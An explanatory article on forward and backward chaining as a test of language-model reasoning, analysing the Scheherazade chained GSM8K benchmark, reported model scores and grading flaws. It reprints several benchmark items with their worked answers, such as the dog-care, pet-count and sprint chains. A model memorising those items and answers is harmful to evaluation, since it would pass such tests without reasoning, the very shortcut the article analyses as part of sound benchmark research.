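# Forward and Backward Chaining as a Test of Reasoning in Language Models: Does the Order of the Premises Matter?

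## Forward and backward chaining, and why order should not matter

Forward chaining and backward chaining are two methods of reasoning from a list of facts and rules. Forward chaining starts from the facts and derives consequences until it reaches the desired conclusion. Backward chaining starts from the conclusion and works back to facts that would establish it. Both are standard in logic and in expert systems, the rule-based programs of an earlier period of artificial intelligence. Researchers have borrowed the names for a kind of test of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They write the same problem with its statements in different orders and compare how often a model answers correctly. The order makes no logical difference, but models have often solved a problem in one order and failed it in another. This raises the question of whether they reason from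 the statements or match the text against familiar patterns.

### Three premises in any order

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, illustrate the point with three short statements:

- If A then B.
- If B then C.
- A is true.

The premises A, "if A then B" and "if B then C" together imply C. A and "if A then B" give B, which together with "if B then C" gives C. C follows in all six possible orders of the premises, because the deduction doesn't depend on their positions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence* defines a sentence as a consequence of a *set* of sentences if one can deduce it from that set, and the members of a set have no order.

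Each of the three lines is a premise, a fact or rule given in the problem from which the answer must follow. "A is true" is a fact. A rule has the form "if X then Y", sometimes with several conditions before the "then". Inferring Y from X and "if X then Y" is called modus ponens, and the example uses it twice. A proof is a series of such steps, each based on premises or earlier results, so B must be proved before C even though the premises can be listed in any order.

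### Searching forward and searching backward

Forward search looks for a proof by keeping a list of everything established so far. Here the list starts with A, the only fact. The procedure looks for a rule whose conditions are all on the list, finds "if A then B", and adds B. It then finds "if B then C" and adds C. The search stops there because C is the conclusion to be proved.

Backward search keeps a list of goals instead. It starts with C, looks for a rule that ends in C, and finds "if B then C", so B becomes the new goal. It then looks for a rule that ends in B and finds "if A then B", so A becomes the goal. A is one of the facts, so no goals remain and the proof is complete.

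Logic textbooks call these procedures forward and backward chaining. Brachman and Levesque (2005), for instance, describe forward-chaining as marking statements "solved" one after another, and back-chaining as searching from the goal to the facts. The names "forward search" and "backward search" are less ambiguous, because language-model researchers also use "chaining" for something else.

A slightly larger problem shows where the procedures differ. The facts are A and D. The rules are "if A then B", "if B then F", "if B and D then C" and "if C then E". The question is whether E is true. "If B then F" is a distracting rule, one that the solution does not need.

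| Step | Forward search | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has A and D. Looks for a rule they satisfy, finds "if A then B", adds B. | Goal is E. Looks for a rule ending in E, finds "if C then E". New goal: C. |
| 2 | Has A, B and D. Goes down the list to "if B then F", adds F. | Looks for a rule ending in C, finds "if B and D then C". New goals: B and D. |
| 3 | Reaches "if B and D then C", adds C. | Looks for a rule ending in B, finds "if A then B". Goals: A and D. |
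| 4 | Reaches "if C then E", adds E, stops. | Looks for A and D among the facts, finds both, stops. |

Forward search wasted a step on F, while backward search never tried the rule for F because the proof doesn't need it. Other distractors slow backward search instead. *5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's online textbook at artint.info, gives an example in which two rules lead to *b*. One requires *d* and *e*, which are facts; the other requires *g* and *e*, but nothing establishes *g*. A backward search that tries the second rule has to backtrack when it can't prove *g*, whereas forward search never uses that rule.

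The order of the text affects how many times a reader must check a rule. Suppose that *n* rules form a single chain with no distractors, and that a reader doing forward search goes down the page, skips rules already used, and returns to the top after reaching the bottom. If the rules are in the order of the proof, the reader finishes in one pass, with *n* checks. If they are in reverse order, each pass yields only one new result, and the reader makes *n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1 = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 checks. With twelve rules, that is 78 checks instead of 12. A reader doing backward search needs 78 checks when the rules are in proof order and 12 when they are reversed. In all four cases the proof has the same twelve steps and the same conclusion. A program can avoid most of the extra work by keeping an index of its rules. According to artint.info, the running time of forward search then grows only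 in proportion to the number of rules.

The two procedures also give the same answer. The rules used in a successful backward search also give a forward proof, and a forward proof can be converted into a backward one, so test builders can use a program to produce the answer key. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, generate sets of 4 to 128 rules about made-up words and use a forward-search program to determine whether the goal follows.

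A simple backward search can loop forever, however, if the rules are in the wrong order. The textbook gives an example with one fact, *c*, and four rules: "*g* if *a*", "*a* if *b*", "*g* if *c*" and "*b* if *a*". A search for *g* that always tries the topmost suitable rule goes from *g* to *a*, from *a* to *b*, from *b* back to *a*, and never stops. If "*g* if *c*" is above "*g* if *a*", the same search finishes almost at once. Checking for repeated goals prevents the loop. Order does not affect what follows logically from the premises, or what can be proved by a procedure that finds every consequence, but a simpler solver can apply each rule correctly and still depend on the order.

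### Three meanings of "forward" and "backward"

Researchers use "forward" and "backward" to describe the order of the text, the direction of search, and whether the solver has to invert a problem's arithmetic. Readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gives an example of how the order of the text can vary. The problem lists F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, and asks for G(F(3)). The solver looks up F(3) to get 7, then G(7) to get −2. The other two lines are distractors. The useful lines are in forward order, the order in which a step-by-step solution uses them. Tao also gives the list as G(9) = 4, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9, F(3) = 7. The useful lines are now in backward order, and the solver's first lookup needs the last line, but the answer is still −2.

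*Scheherazade* (Miner, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) uses "forward chaining" and "backward chaining" to describe the order of the text. It links several word problems into one long problem, so that each depends on the one before it (forward) or the one after it (backward). The terms describe how the long problem is written, but not necessarily how a model solves it.

The solver, however, chooses the direction of search. With Tao's list, it can start from the input 3 and obtain 7 and then −2, which is forward search. It can also start from the value it has to find, notice that G needs an input, and compute F(3) to get one, which is backward search. Both methods work on both lists. Chen and colleagues observe that premises in backward order line up with a proof by backward chaining, and the count of 12 checks against 78 shows how much work a solver would save when premise order and search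 direction match. But a model that reads backward text need not search backward, and its final answer does not show which direction it used.

Inverted arithmetic is different again. It is a reverse problem, which gives a result and asks for one of the quantities that produced it. For example, Mrs. Lim has 200 gallons of milk, sells some, and has 24 gallons left; how much did she sell? The amount sold determines the amount left, but the solver has to work backward, turning 200 − *x* = 24 into *x* = 200 − 24 = 176. Reordering the information does not change this, since "Mrs. Lim has 24 gallons left after selling part of her 200" requires the same inversion.

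The problem about Mrs. Lim's milk is a shortened version of one from GSM8K, a public set of 8,500 grade-school maths word problems, each solvable in two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released the set in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Many tests of premise order start from these problems, although Miner and colleagues point out that by 2024 most leading models already solved over 94% of them in their original form.

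### How language models read and write

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) describe in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* how a transformer produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and takes the whole text as input for the next token. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), each position draws only on earlier positions within a single pass through the network. So if "if B then C" comes before "if A then B", the network processes the first premise without any information from the second. Whatever the model writes afterwards can draw on both.

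A single pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out. The model can get past this limit by writing down intermediate results. Once it has written "B is true", the next pass can start from that result instead of deriving it again. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call such a series of intermediate steps a chain of thought, and obtained it by putting a few worked solutions in the prompt. Writing out the steps can greatly improve accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters on GSM8K, it solved 20.6% of the test problems if it wrote out its solution and 5.2% if it had to give the answer directly.

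Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training one such model with a combination of examples of written-out thinking and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. The chains can run to thousands of tokens even for simple questions. Jiang and Zhai gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 descriptions of people standing in a line and asked whether one person was in front of another. At high reasoning effort, the model wrote about 2,000 tokens on average before giving a one-word answer to the original version of a problem, and about 3,500 for a reworded version.

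Diffusion language models fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, so they can settle the reasoning before they settle an answer that appears earlier in the text. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that these models kept their accuracy when prompted to put the answer first, while left-to-right models lost much of theirs.

### What a change of order can test

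A solver that applies the rules should give the same answer to a problem whatever the order of its premises, though some orders may take more lookups and a longer chain of thought. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which people prefer some premise orders to others, but they add that order does not drastically affect human performance, especially on problems that need only modus ponens.

A solver that follows familiar text patterns should behave differently. It may use a shortcut, which is a rule that gives right answers on familiar problems without carrying out the required inference. One such rule is "answer with the last number on the page". On "F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2", it returns −2, which is correct. With the two equations swapped, it returns 7, which is wrong. A test that used only the forward order could not distinguish this shortcut from composing the two functions.

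Jiang and Zhai formalize this idea by counting a model as competent at a task only if it correctly answers every problem in the family, in every version that preserves the answer. A finite test can show that a model fails this requirement but not that it meets it. For two versions of a yes-or-no problem, they let *R* be the share of pairs with both answers right, *D* the share with both wrong, and *U* the share with exactly one right. Then *R* + *D* + *U* = 1, and average accuracy is *R* + *U*/2.

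A solver that applies rules should not produce the pairs in *U*, and average scores can hide them. On the line-of-people problems, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original versions and 72.0% on versions with reshuffled and partly reworded premises. Out of roughly 1,800 pairs, the model got 278 right only in the original version and 314 right only in the altered one, so the differences nearly cancelled out in the averages.

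Pairs with both answers wrong are weak evidence about order, since the problem may have been too hard. Rule-following predicts pairs with both answers right, but some shortcuts also work however the premises are shuffled. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that the line-of-people problems allow one. The questions always concern the two people at the ends of the line. The person at the front appears in only one premise, so a solver can find that premise, see that this person has someone behind and nobody in front, and answer without connecting the rest of the line.

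A model's answers can meet the requirement that order not matter even if the model still represents the order internally. Tao measured how distinctly 16 small models represented different orderings of the same list, and found that more accurate models tended to keep the orderings more distinct. The rank correlation was 0.86 on two-step problems with four distractor chains. It fell to 0.62 on three-step problems, where it was no longer statistically conclusive after Tao controlled for model size.

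## How word problems are linked into forward and backward chains

Scheherazade, which Miner and colleagues developed at Yale University, links word problems into a chain by making a fact in one problem depend on the answer to another. For example, a man in the second problem looks after 12 dogs if a boy in the first is 5 years old, and 10 dogs otherwise. The solver is supposed to work out the boy's age before calculating anything about the dogs.

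### Splitting a problem and altering it

Miner and colleagues split each source problem into four parts, then write a false version of two of the parts. They illustrate the parts with a small problem about apples.

| Part | Symbol | Apple problem |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | A1 | Alice has 3 apples. |
| Remaining premises | Ap | Bob has 2 apples. |
| Question | Aq | How many apples do Alice and Bob have in total? |
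| Conclusion | Ac | Alice and Bob have 5 apples in total. |
| False conclusion | Ac′ | Alice and Bob have 7 apples in total. |
| Alternative first premise | A1′ | Alice has 4 apples. |

The paper gives no false versions for the apple example, so the last two rows show what they might look like. It also misprints the conclusion as 3 apples. The alternative first premise must not lead to the original conclusion. For example, if Alice has 4 apples, the total is 6, so a solver who uses the wrong premise gets the wrong answer. The remaining premises may run to several sentences or be absent.

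### Linking two problems forward

A program links problem A forward to problem B by joining pieces of text in one of two ways, which it chooses at random. The plus sign means that one piece follows another.

- A1 + Ap + (if Ac then B1, otherwise B1′) + Bp + Bq
- A1 + Ap + (if Ac′ then B1′, otherwise B1) + Bp + Bq

The first form uses the true conclusion of A as its condition, so the "then" branch applies. The second uses the false conclusion, so the "otherwise" branch applies. The text no longer includes A's question, but the solver still has to answer it to determine whether the condition is true.

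An example of length 2 in the paper's appendix begins with the ages of Emily's four children. Amy is 5 years older than Jackson, and Corey is 2 years older than Amy. Jason is 10, a year younger than Corey. A condition links this to the second problem. If Jackson is exactly 5, Joseph takes care of 12 dogs; otherwise, he takes care of 10. Each dog takes half an hour a day. The final question is how many hours a week Joseph spends on the dogs.

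Corey is 10 + 1 = 11, so Amy is 11 − 2 = 9 and Jackson is 9 − 5 = 4. The condition is false, so Joseph has 10 dogs. They take 10 × 0.5 = 5 hours a day, or 35 hours a week. A solver who took the wrong branch would get 42 hours.

This example uses the second form. It also shows that a forward chain can require inverted arithmetic, because the solver is told how much older Amy is than Jackson and has to subtract to get Jackson's age.

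The forward example in the paper's main text contains a misprint. The condition uses 16 dollars, but the income works out to 18. Read literally, the condition is false, so the solver would use the altered premise. This breaks the paper's rule that the correct branch holds the original premise.

### Linking two problems backward

A backward chain opens with the condition. There are again two forms:

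- (if Bc then A1, otherwise A1′) + Ap + B1 + Bp + Aq
- (if Bc′ then A1′, otherwise A1) + Ap + B1 + Bp + Aq

Here the solver needs the answer to B to find A's first premise, but B's premises come after A's. The final question is about A.

The example in the appendix opens with a condition about Christina, whose details come later. If Christina will spend exactly $22 on gift bags, Jan has four times as many pets as Marcia; otherwise, Jan has three times as many. Marcia has two more pets than Cindy, who has four. The details about the gift bags come next. Christina has invited 16 friends, needs 0.75 bags per guest, and pays $2 a bag. The question is how many pets Jan, Marcia and Cindy have altogether.

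Christina needs 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags, which cost 24 dollars. The condition is false, so Jan has three times as many pets as Marcia. Marcia has 4 + 2 = 6, Jan has 3 × 6 = 18, and the total is 18 + 6 + 4 = 28. Taking the wrong branch would give a total of 34.

### The same blocks in reverse

The formulas make the two kinds of chain look more different than they are, because the forward chain of A and B ends with B's question and the backward chain ends with A's. Swapping the letters in the first backward form gives:

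(if Ac then B1, otherwise B1′) + Bp + A1 + Ap + Bq

These are the same pieces as in the first forward form, but the blocks "A1 + Ap" and "(if Ac then B1, otherwise B1′) + Bp" have swapped places. The question is still at the end. Moving the condition about Jackson and the sentence about half an hour per dog to the top, before the part about Emily's children, turns the problem about Joseph's dogs into a backward chain, and the answer is still 35.

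The same holds for longer chains. Suppose the problems have numbers in the order in which a solver must solve them. Block 1 contains all the premises of problem 1. Each later block contains a condition about the previous answer, the two candidates for the next problem's first premise, and that problem's remaining premises. Leaving aside the random choice between the two forms of each condition, the general pattern is:

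- Forward: block 1 + block 2 + … + block *n* + question *n*
- Backward: block *n* + … + block 2 + block 1 + question *n*

Miner and colleagues number backward chains from the top of the page, so their problem 1 is the one that the solver finishes last.

A backward example of length 4 shows how the conditions accumulate:

| Order in the text | Condition at the start of the block | If true | Otherwise | Answer to this block's problem |
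|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chest held exactly 615 gems | James runs 2 sprints, 3 times a week | 3 sprints, 3 times a week | 540 metres |
| 2 | Billy sold exactly 9 DVDs | The chest held 200 diamonds | 175 diamonds | 595 gems |
| 3 | Joshua has exactly 3 Lego sets left | Billy's first 3 customers bought 2 DVDs each | 1 DVD each | 7 DVDs |
| 4 | None | | | 2 Lego sets |

The solver can't settle anything until the last block. Joshua had 13 Lego sets, sold some at $15 each, bought 8 video games at $20 each and had $5 left. He therefore made $165 by selling 11 sets, which left him with 2. That settles the condition about Billy's customers, and the solver can then work up the table to James, whose weekly distance is the subject of the final question.

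### What changes with the direction

The most obvious effect of reversing the blocks is that each condition now comes before the facts that settle it. The sentences, the arithmetic, the number of conditions and the answer stay the same. A reader can settle each condition in a forward chain on reaching it, but in a backward chain of length *n* must read past *n* − 1 unsettled conditions before reaching a problem that can be solved on its own.

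The reversal also moves the final question away from the premises it concerns. In a forward chain, the last problem's premises come immediately before its question. In the backward example about pets, the whole gift-bag problem comes between them, and in a backward chain of length 10, nine other blocks do. A lower score on backward chains could therefore reflect trouble with unsettled conditions, trouble finding the relevant premises again, or both. Putting unrelated text before the question of a forward chain would help to separate these causes, because it would increase the distance without changing the order of the blocks.

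The reversal changes the order of the blocks but not the order of the sentences within each block, so it is a different test from shuffling the premises of a single problem.

Both kinds of chain include conditions that may be false, which ordinary GSM8K problems lack. In a sample of wrong answers from two OpenAI models, Miner and colleagues found that the models occasionally treated a condition as a fact. Given a link that began "if it is true there are 17 ripe oranges", a model would assume there were 17 and try to make the premises fit. This can happen in either direction, so a low score on chains is not by itself evidence that a model has trouble with order.

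The full test set, GSM8K-Scheherazade, has 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward chains at every length from 2 to 10, or 18,000 in all. The paper doesn't describe them as matched pairs, and its forward and backward examples of the same length use different source problems. With 1,000 chains in each direction at each length, differences between the source problems should mostly average out. But matched pairs would let researchers count the problems that a model solves in one version and fails in the other, as Jiang and Zhai did.

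### Which problems can be linked, and how many chains they make

Miner and colleagues require the source problems to be edited first so that names are unique across the set and there are no pronouns, because "he" could refer to several people once the program has joined the problems. John, the man with the dogs in GSM8K, becomes Joseph in the chains, and James, the 10-year-old in Emily's family, becomes Jason. The examples still keep some pronouns where the name is close by, as in "Joshua has 13 lego sets and he sells them".

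Any fact in a GSM8K question also has to move to a separate sentence, because a forward chain omits the question when another problem follows. For example, the original problem about pets ends by asking for the total "if Cindy has four pets", so the edited version states Cindy's number of pets separately. Every problem also needs a false conclusion. Miner and colleagues say that software can do part of this preparation but that some datasets may need manual work.

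The number of possible chains grows very quickly with length. With 50 source problems there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs, and each link has two forms, which makes 4,900 forward chains of length 2. At length 10 there are about 1.9 × 10^19. Miner and colleagues put the total at about 5.64 × 10^79, which is roughly the sum of the chains of every length up to 50 in both directions. In a later abstract for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they suggest using such chains to train models as well as to test them. The earlier version of the paper gives the address of a public repository for the data and code, while in the NeurIPS abstract they promise to release both on publication.

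However, this total overstates the variety. Because of how the problems are linked, all the chains that can be made from 50 problems have at most 50 different final answers between them.

### The correct branch restores the original premise

In the first form of a forward link, the condition is the true conclusion Ac, and the "then" branch contains B1. In the second form, the condition is the false conclusion Ac′, and the "otherwise" branch contains B1. The correct branch is therefore B1 in both forms, never the altered premise. Combining B1 with Bp and Bq restores the original, unlinked problem B. Backward links work the same way with A and B exchanged.

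The paper's six appendix examples contain 18 links in total, and in every one the correct branch matches the fact in the original GSM8K problem. For example, Joseph has 10 dogs because John had 10 dogs in the original. The final answers (35 hours, 28 pets and 540 metres) also match those of the original problems.

This lets a model take a shortcut. A model that remembers the problem about the dogs can ignore Emily's children, fill in 10 dogs from memory and answer 35. It could even remember only the answer. Miner and colleagues designed the random branches so that a model could not "simply memorize the format". The branches do prevent it from learning that the first option is always right, but it can still recognize the option it has seen before. This is a real risk for GSM8K, since Miner and colleagues list the use of existing benchmarks in training among their reasons for building a new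 one.

Sometimes a solver could spot the right branch without remembering anything. One chain offers a choice between 252 and 273 eggs a day, which Lloyd sells by the dozen. Over a week, 252 eggs a day come to exactly 147 dozen, while 273 come to 159.25 dozen. Someone used to school problems would prefer 252 because it gives a whole number of dozens.

A program could prevent this shortcut by making the altered premise correct half the time. If the link were "Joseph has 12 dogs if Jackson is exactly 4," the answer would be 42, and a model relying on memory would get it wrong. But someone would have to work out a new answer for each altered problem, whereas the existing design can use the answer key from GSM8K.

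The shortcut makes high scores harder to interpret than low ones, because a model that relied on it entirely would do equally well in both directions. But the shortcut may be easier to use in a forward chain, which ends with the last problem nearly intact and next to its own question. A backward chain separates that problem from its question, which could make the original harder to recognize.

### What guessing would score

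Suppose a solver does all the arithmetic correctly but tosses a coin at every link. Only the last link affects the premises of the final question, so the solver gets the final answer right half the time, however long the chain is. If the grader also requires the correct answer to every earlier problem, all *n* − 1 tosses have to be right, and the expected score is 1/2^(*n* − 1).

| Chain length | Score if only the final answer counts | Score if every answer counts |
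|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.2% |

Always choosing "otherwise" should do no better over a large set, because the program picks the form of each link at random. It would do rather well on the appendix examples, where 13 of the 18 conditions are false, including all three in each chain of length 4.

Miner and colleagues' grading program looks for the answer to every problem in the chain, which makes guessing a poor strategy on long chains. But a model that has memorized the original problems could still pass by writing out all their answers, since the earlier answers in the chain are also the same as in GSM8K.

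The check on earlier answers also matters because, on average, half the links can hide a mistake. In the length-4 example, suppose a solver miscounts Joshua's remaining Lego sets as 3 instead of 2. The solver then takes the wrong branch, has Billy's first three customers buy 2 DVDs each, and gets 10 DVDs instead of 7. But the next condition is that Billy sold exactly 9. Both 10 and 7 fail that condition, so the solver still goes on to 175 diamonds, 595 gems and the correct final answer of 540 metres.

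When a link tests a false conclusion, any wrong answer leads to the correct branch unless it matches that conclusion. If the link tests the true conclusion instead, every wrong answer leads to the altered premise. If the two forms are equally common and the wrong answer never matches the false conclusion, a mistake made *m* links before the final problem affects the final answer with probability 1/2^*m*, or about 6% when four links remain. Grading only the final answer would therefore miss most early mistakes in long chains.

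But requiring every answer can also penalize sound reasoning. A solver can reject the condition about Jackson without working out Jackson's age, because if Jackson were 5, Amy would be 10, Corey 12 and Jason 11, but Jason is 10. The solver then knows that Joseph has 10 dogs and correctly answers 35 without stating that Jackson is 4. Miner and colleagues found that their program sometimes marked such solutions wrong, and these false negatives made up 3.75% of the errors they examined.

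## Accuracy on forward and backward chains

Miner and colleagues tested four models that were current in 2024. One was o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The other three were conventional language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chains had 2 to 10 problems. They report using 1,000 chains for each length and direction, or 200 for o1-preview. A chain counted as solved only if the grading program found the correct answer to every problem in it.

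### The scores

GPT-4o solved half of the ten-problem chains in forward order and almost none in backward order. The reasoning model solved most chains in both directions and did better on the backward ones.

| Model | Chain length | Forward | Backward | Direction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 50.0% | 5.5% | +44.5 points |
| o1-preview | 10 | 81.5% | 92.5% | −11.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 28.0% | 87.9% | −59.9 points |

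The direction gap is forward accuracy minus backward accuracy, so a negative gap means that the model did better on backward chains.

All three conventional models, including Claude, did better on backward chains than on forward ones at length 2, but worse at longer lengths. By contrast, o1-preview did better on backward chains at nearly every length. In their abstract, Miner and colleagues call o1-preview "the only one to perform better at backward reasoning", which is true for longer chains but not for chains of length 2.

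### How much of the decline comes from length

A longer chain gives a model more chances to make a mistake, whatever the order. GPT-4o solved 97.1% of single problems. If it did equally well on each problem in a chain, and its mistakes were independent, it would solve 0.971^*n* of the chains of length *n*. That is 94% at length 2, 86% at length 5 and 75% at length 10. At length 10, GPT-4o scored about 25 points below this baseline on forward chains and 69 points below it on backward chains.

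The baseline leaves out checking the conditions and choosing branches. If *q* is the chance of handling a link correctly, the expected score on a chain of ten, which has nine links, is 0.971^10 × *q*^9. GPT-4o's forward score of 50% then implies a *q* of about 96%, and its backward score of 5.5% implies a *q* of about 75%. The scores differ much more than the per-link rates because errors compound over nine links.

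However, a fixed *q* for each direction can't produce the crossover, because the direction with the higher *q* would score higher at every length. Either backward links become harder as the number of unsettled conditions grows, or something else lowered the forward scores on chains of two.

### How many chains the scores rest on

GPT-4o was probably tested on 200 chains per length and direction, like o1-preview, and not the stated 1,000. All 18 of its scores on chains (nine lengths in two directions) are multiples of half a percentage point, as they must be with 200 chains. With 1,000 chains, a score could be any multiple of a tenth of a point, so each would have a one-in-five chance of fitting this pattern, and the chance that all 18 would fit is about one in 4 trillion. Claude's score of 87.9% can't come from a sample of 200.

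The smaller sample makes little difference to the conclusion about GPT-4o. With 200 chains in each direction, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy gap at length 10 is about 37 to 52 points.

The gap is less certain for o1-preview, which solved 163 of 200 forward chains and 185 of 200 backward ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.815 × 0.185/200 + 0.925 × 0.075/200), or about 3.3 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 4.5 to 17.5 points in favour of backward chains. If direction made no difference, a gap at least this large, favouring either kind of chain, would occur about once in a thousand tries.

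This calculation treats the chains as independent, but they reuse the same problems. The problems about Christina's gift bags and the treasure chest each appear in two of the three backward examples in the appendix. If the chains draw on 50 source problems, each problem appears in a fifth of the chains of ten. One problem that o1-preview tends to misread could therefore cause errors in many chains, so the interval is probably somewhat too narrow. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the backward advantage, because it appears at nearly every length.

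### Claude's score on chains of two

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 98.6% of single problems. If its mistakes were independent, it would have solved about 97% of chains of two. It solved 87.9% of backward chains, modestly below that estimate, and 28.0% of forward chains.

Claude's score of 28% on forward chains is lower than guessing would produce. A solver that did the arithmetic as well as Claude would score about 49% if it chose a branch at random at the link or always assumed the condition was true. Claude would have to pick the wrong branch more often than the right one for bad reasoning about the link to explain its score, but it handled the same kind of condition well in backward chains.

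The grading program is a more likely explanation, although this is an inference and not something Miner and colleagues report. A forward chain leaves out the first problem's question, so Claude may often have reached the right final answer without stating the earlier answer, which the program also requires. A backward chain may lead the solver to write out more of its working, because it has to set aside the condition at the top, solve a problem further down, and then apply the result to that condition.

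If Claude solved as many forward chains as backward ones, the program must have rejected about two thirds of its correct forward solutions, a very high rate of false negatives. The paper's check of the grading can't rule this out, because it covered only errors from GPT-4o and o1-preview. Someone with Claude's written solutions could test the explanation by grading only the final answers. The forward score should rise to around 90% if the grading was at fault, and stay well below that if Claude took the wrong branches.

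Like Claude, GPT-4o and the remaining conventional model did worse on forward chains at length 2. A milder form of the same fault may have lowered their scores too, which would explain the whole crossover. The scores at length 2 are therefore poor evidence that short backward chains are easier for conventional models.

### What the models got wrong

Miner and colleagues read a random sample of wrong answers by GPT-4o and o1-preview and report that 3.75% of the errors were false negatives. They give the sample size as 40, which can't be the total, because 3.75% of 40 is 1.5. They could mean 40 errors for each model, which would make 80 errors and three false negatives, or 40 for each model in each direction, which would make 160 errors and six false negatives.

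Misunderstandings of the text were the largest group of errors. In one case, a problem added 25% to a $40 grocery bill. The model treated it as a reverse problem, taking $40 as the amount after the increase, and calculated 40/1.25 = 32 instead of 40 × 1.25 = 50. This mistake has nothing to do with the order of the blocks, and the same model could make it on the problem alone.

Other misunderstandings came from the links. Both models sometimes treated a condition as a fact, as with the 17 ripe oranges. This resembles backward search, except that a backward search abandons a goal that the facts don't support, while the models kept the statement and changed the facts to fit it.

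A sample of wrong answers probably understates how often this happens. About half the conditions are true, and a model that assumes one of these is true takes the correct branch. If it also writes down the number from the condition, the program finds the intermediate answer it checks for, and the chain counts as solved even though the model never did the first calculation.

The authors label another group of errors "wrong path". Some models solved an intermediate problem correctly and then followed the wrong branch, and some skipped a step. Others invented a path that the problem did not contain. In those cases, the model reached the right intermediate answer and, when this did not match the number in the condition, changed figures in its working until it did. The authors found no plain calculation errors.

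All the GPT-4o errors in the sample were misunderstandings, while those of o1-preview were more varied. Miner and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may misunderstand a problem before it can make any other kind of mistake, but they say this needs more work. Outside the sample, they saw GPT-4o repeat the same incorrect calculation until it reached the output limit, after around 100,000 characters.

GPT-4o's sample had no false negatives, but they made up 7.5% of the errors sampled from o1-preview. This allows a rough check of whether grading could explain why o1-preview did better on backward chains. At length 10, it failed 37 forward chains and 15 backward ones, a difference of 22. If half of its sampled errors came from forward chains, and all the false negatives were among them, the false-negative rate for forward chains would be 15%, or about 6 of the 37 failures. Even a rate of 38%, the top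 of the 95% interval for three cases out of 20, would account for only 14 of them. The rate could be higher on chains of ten than in the whole sample, because long chains have more answers for the program to miss. But grading probably explains only part of o1-preview's gap.

The same evidence makes GPT-4o's low backward score more credible. When the authors read its wrong answers, they found real mistakes.

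### Pairs of problems without conditions

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) used much simpler links in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*. They joined GSM8K problems into 1,200 pairs, in which the answer to the first problem, X, is used as a number in the second. In their example, a third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands and two thirds of those are female, so X, the number of female Scottish unicorns, is 6. In the second problem, Zack's locker is half as big as Timothy's, Peter's is a quarter as big as Zack's, and Peter's is X cubic inches. Zack's locker is therefore 24 cubic inches and Timothy's is 48.

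The locker problem is a reverse problem because the solver has to undo the two fractions. But the pair is still a forward chain, because the unicorns come first.

The prompt states both questions and tells the model to use the answer to the first, X, in the second. The model therefore has no branches to choose between and is told that it needs X. X is also chosen so that the second problem's answer differs from the one in GSM8K. This removes the memory shortcut that Scheherazade allows, because a model that relied on the original size of Timothy's locker would get this version wrong.

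Changing a number in a problem can produce nonsense, such as half a person. To catch such cases, Hosseini and colleagues generated 16 solutions to each altered problem with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. If fewer than four matched the expected answer, they inspected the problem by hand. They revised about a quarter of the questions.

They then compared accuracy on pairs with the accuracy that independent mistakes would produce:

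Δ = *S*_comp − *S*₁ × *S*₂

Here *S*_comp is accuracy on the pairs, *S*₁ is accuracy on the original problems alone, and *S*₂ is accuracy on the altered problems alone, with X already filled in. A negative Δ means joining the problems made them harder. Nearly every model had a negative Δ, and within each family Δ was more negative for the smaller or cheaper model.

| Larger model | Points below expectation | Smaller model | Points below expectation |
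|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.8 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.9 | Llama 3 8B | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18.0 | Gemma 2 9B | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 2.6 | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.9 |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored above 90% on GSM8K itself, so the original problems had hidden most of the difference.

GPT-4o lost only 1.1 points. If each link in a Scheherazade chain had lowered accuracy by as little, GPT-4o would have solved about 67% of the forward chains of ten, not 50%. The conditions, the missing questions and the grading program could all have contributed to the rest of the loss. A low score on forward chains therefore doesn't show that a model has trouble carrying a number from one problem to the next.

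Weaker models had difficulty using the answer to one problem in the next. Hosseini and colleagues gave four Llama and Gemma models the second problem alone, after an unrelated problem, and after the problem that supplied X. The unrelated problem lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy dropped more when the models needed X, even if they had just worked out X correctly, so the extra text does not fully explain the drop.

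Several models solved the first problem of a pair less often when a second question followed it, even though the first answer did not depend on the second question. They ignored words such as "each" or left out a multiplication when the problem gave a monthly figure.

Writing a program instead of a prose solution helped the smaller models most. Llama 3 8B solved 69% more pairs this way, and Llama 3 70B solved 2% more. Each program set X to the result of the first calculation, so the computer carried that number into the second. Because the computer also did the arithmetic, it is hard to tell which kind of help mattered.

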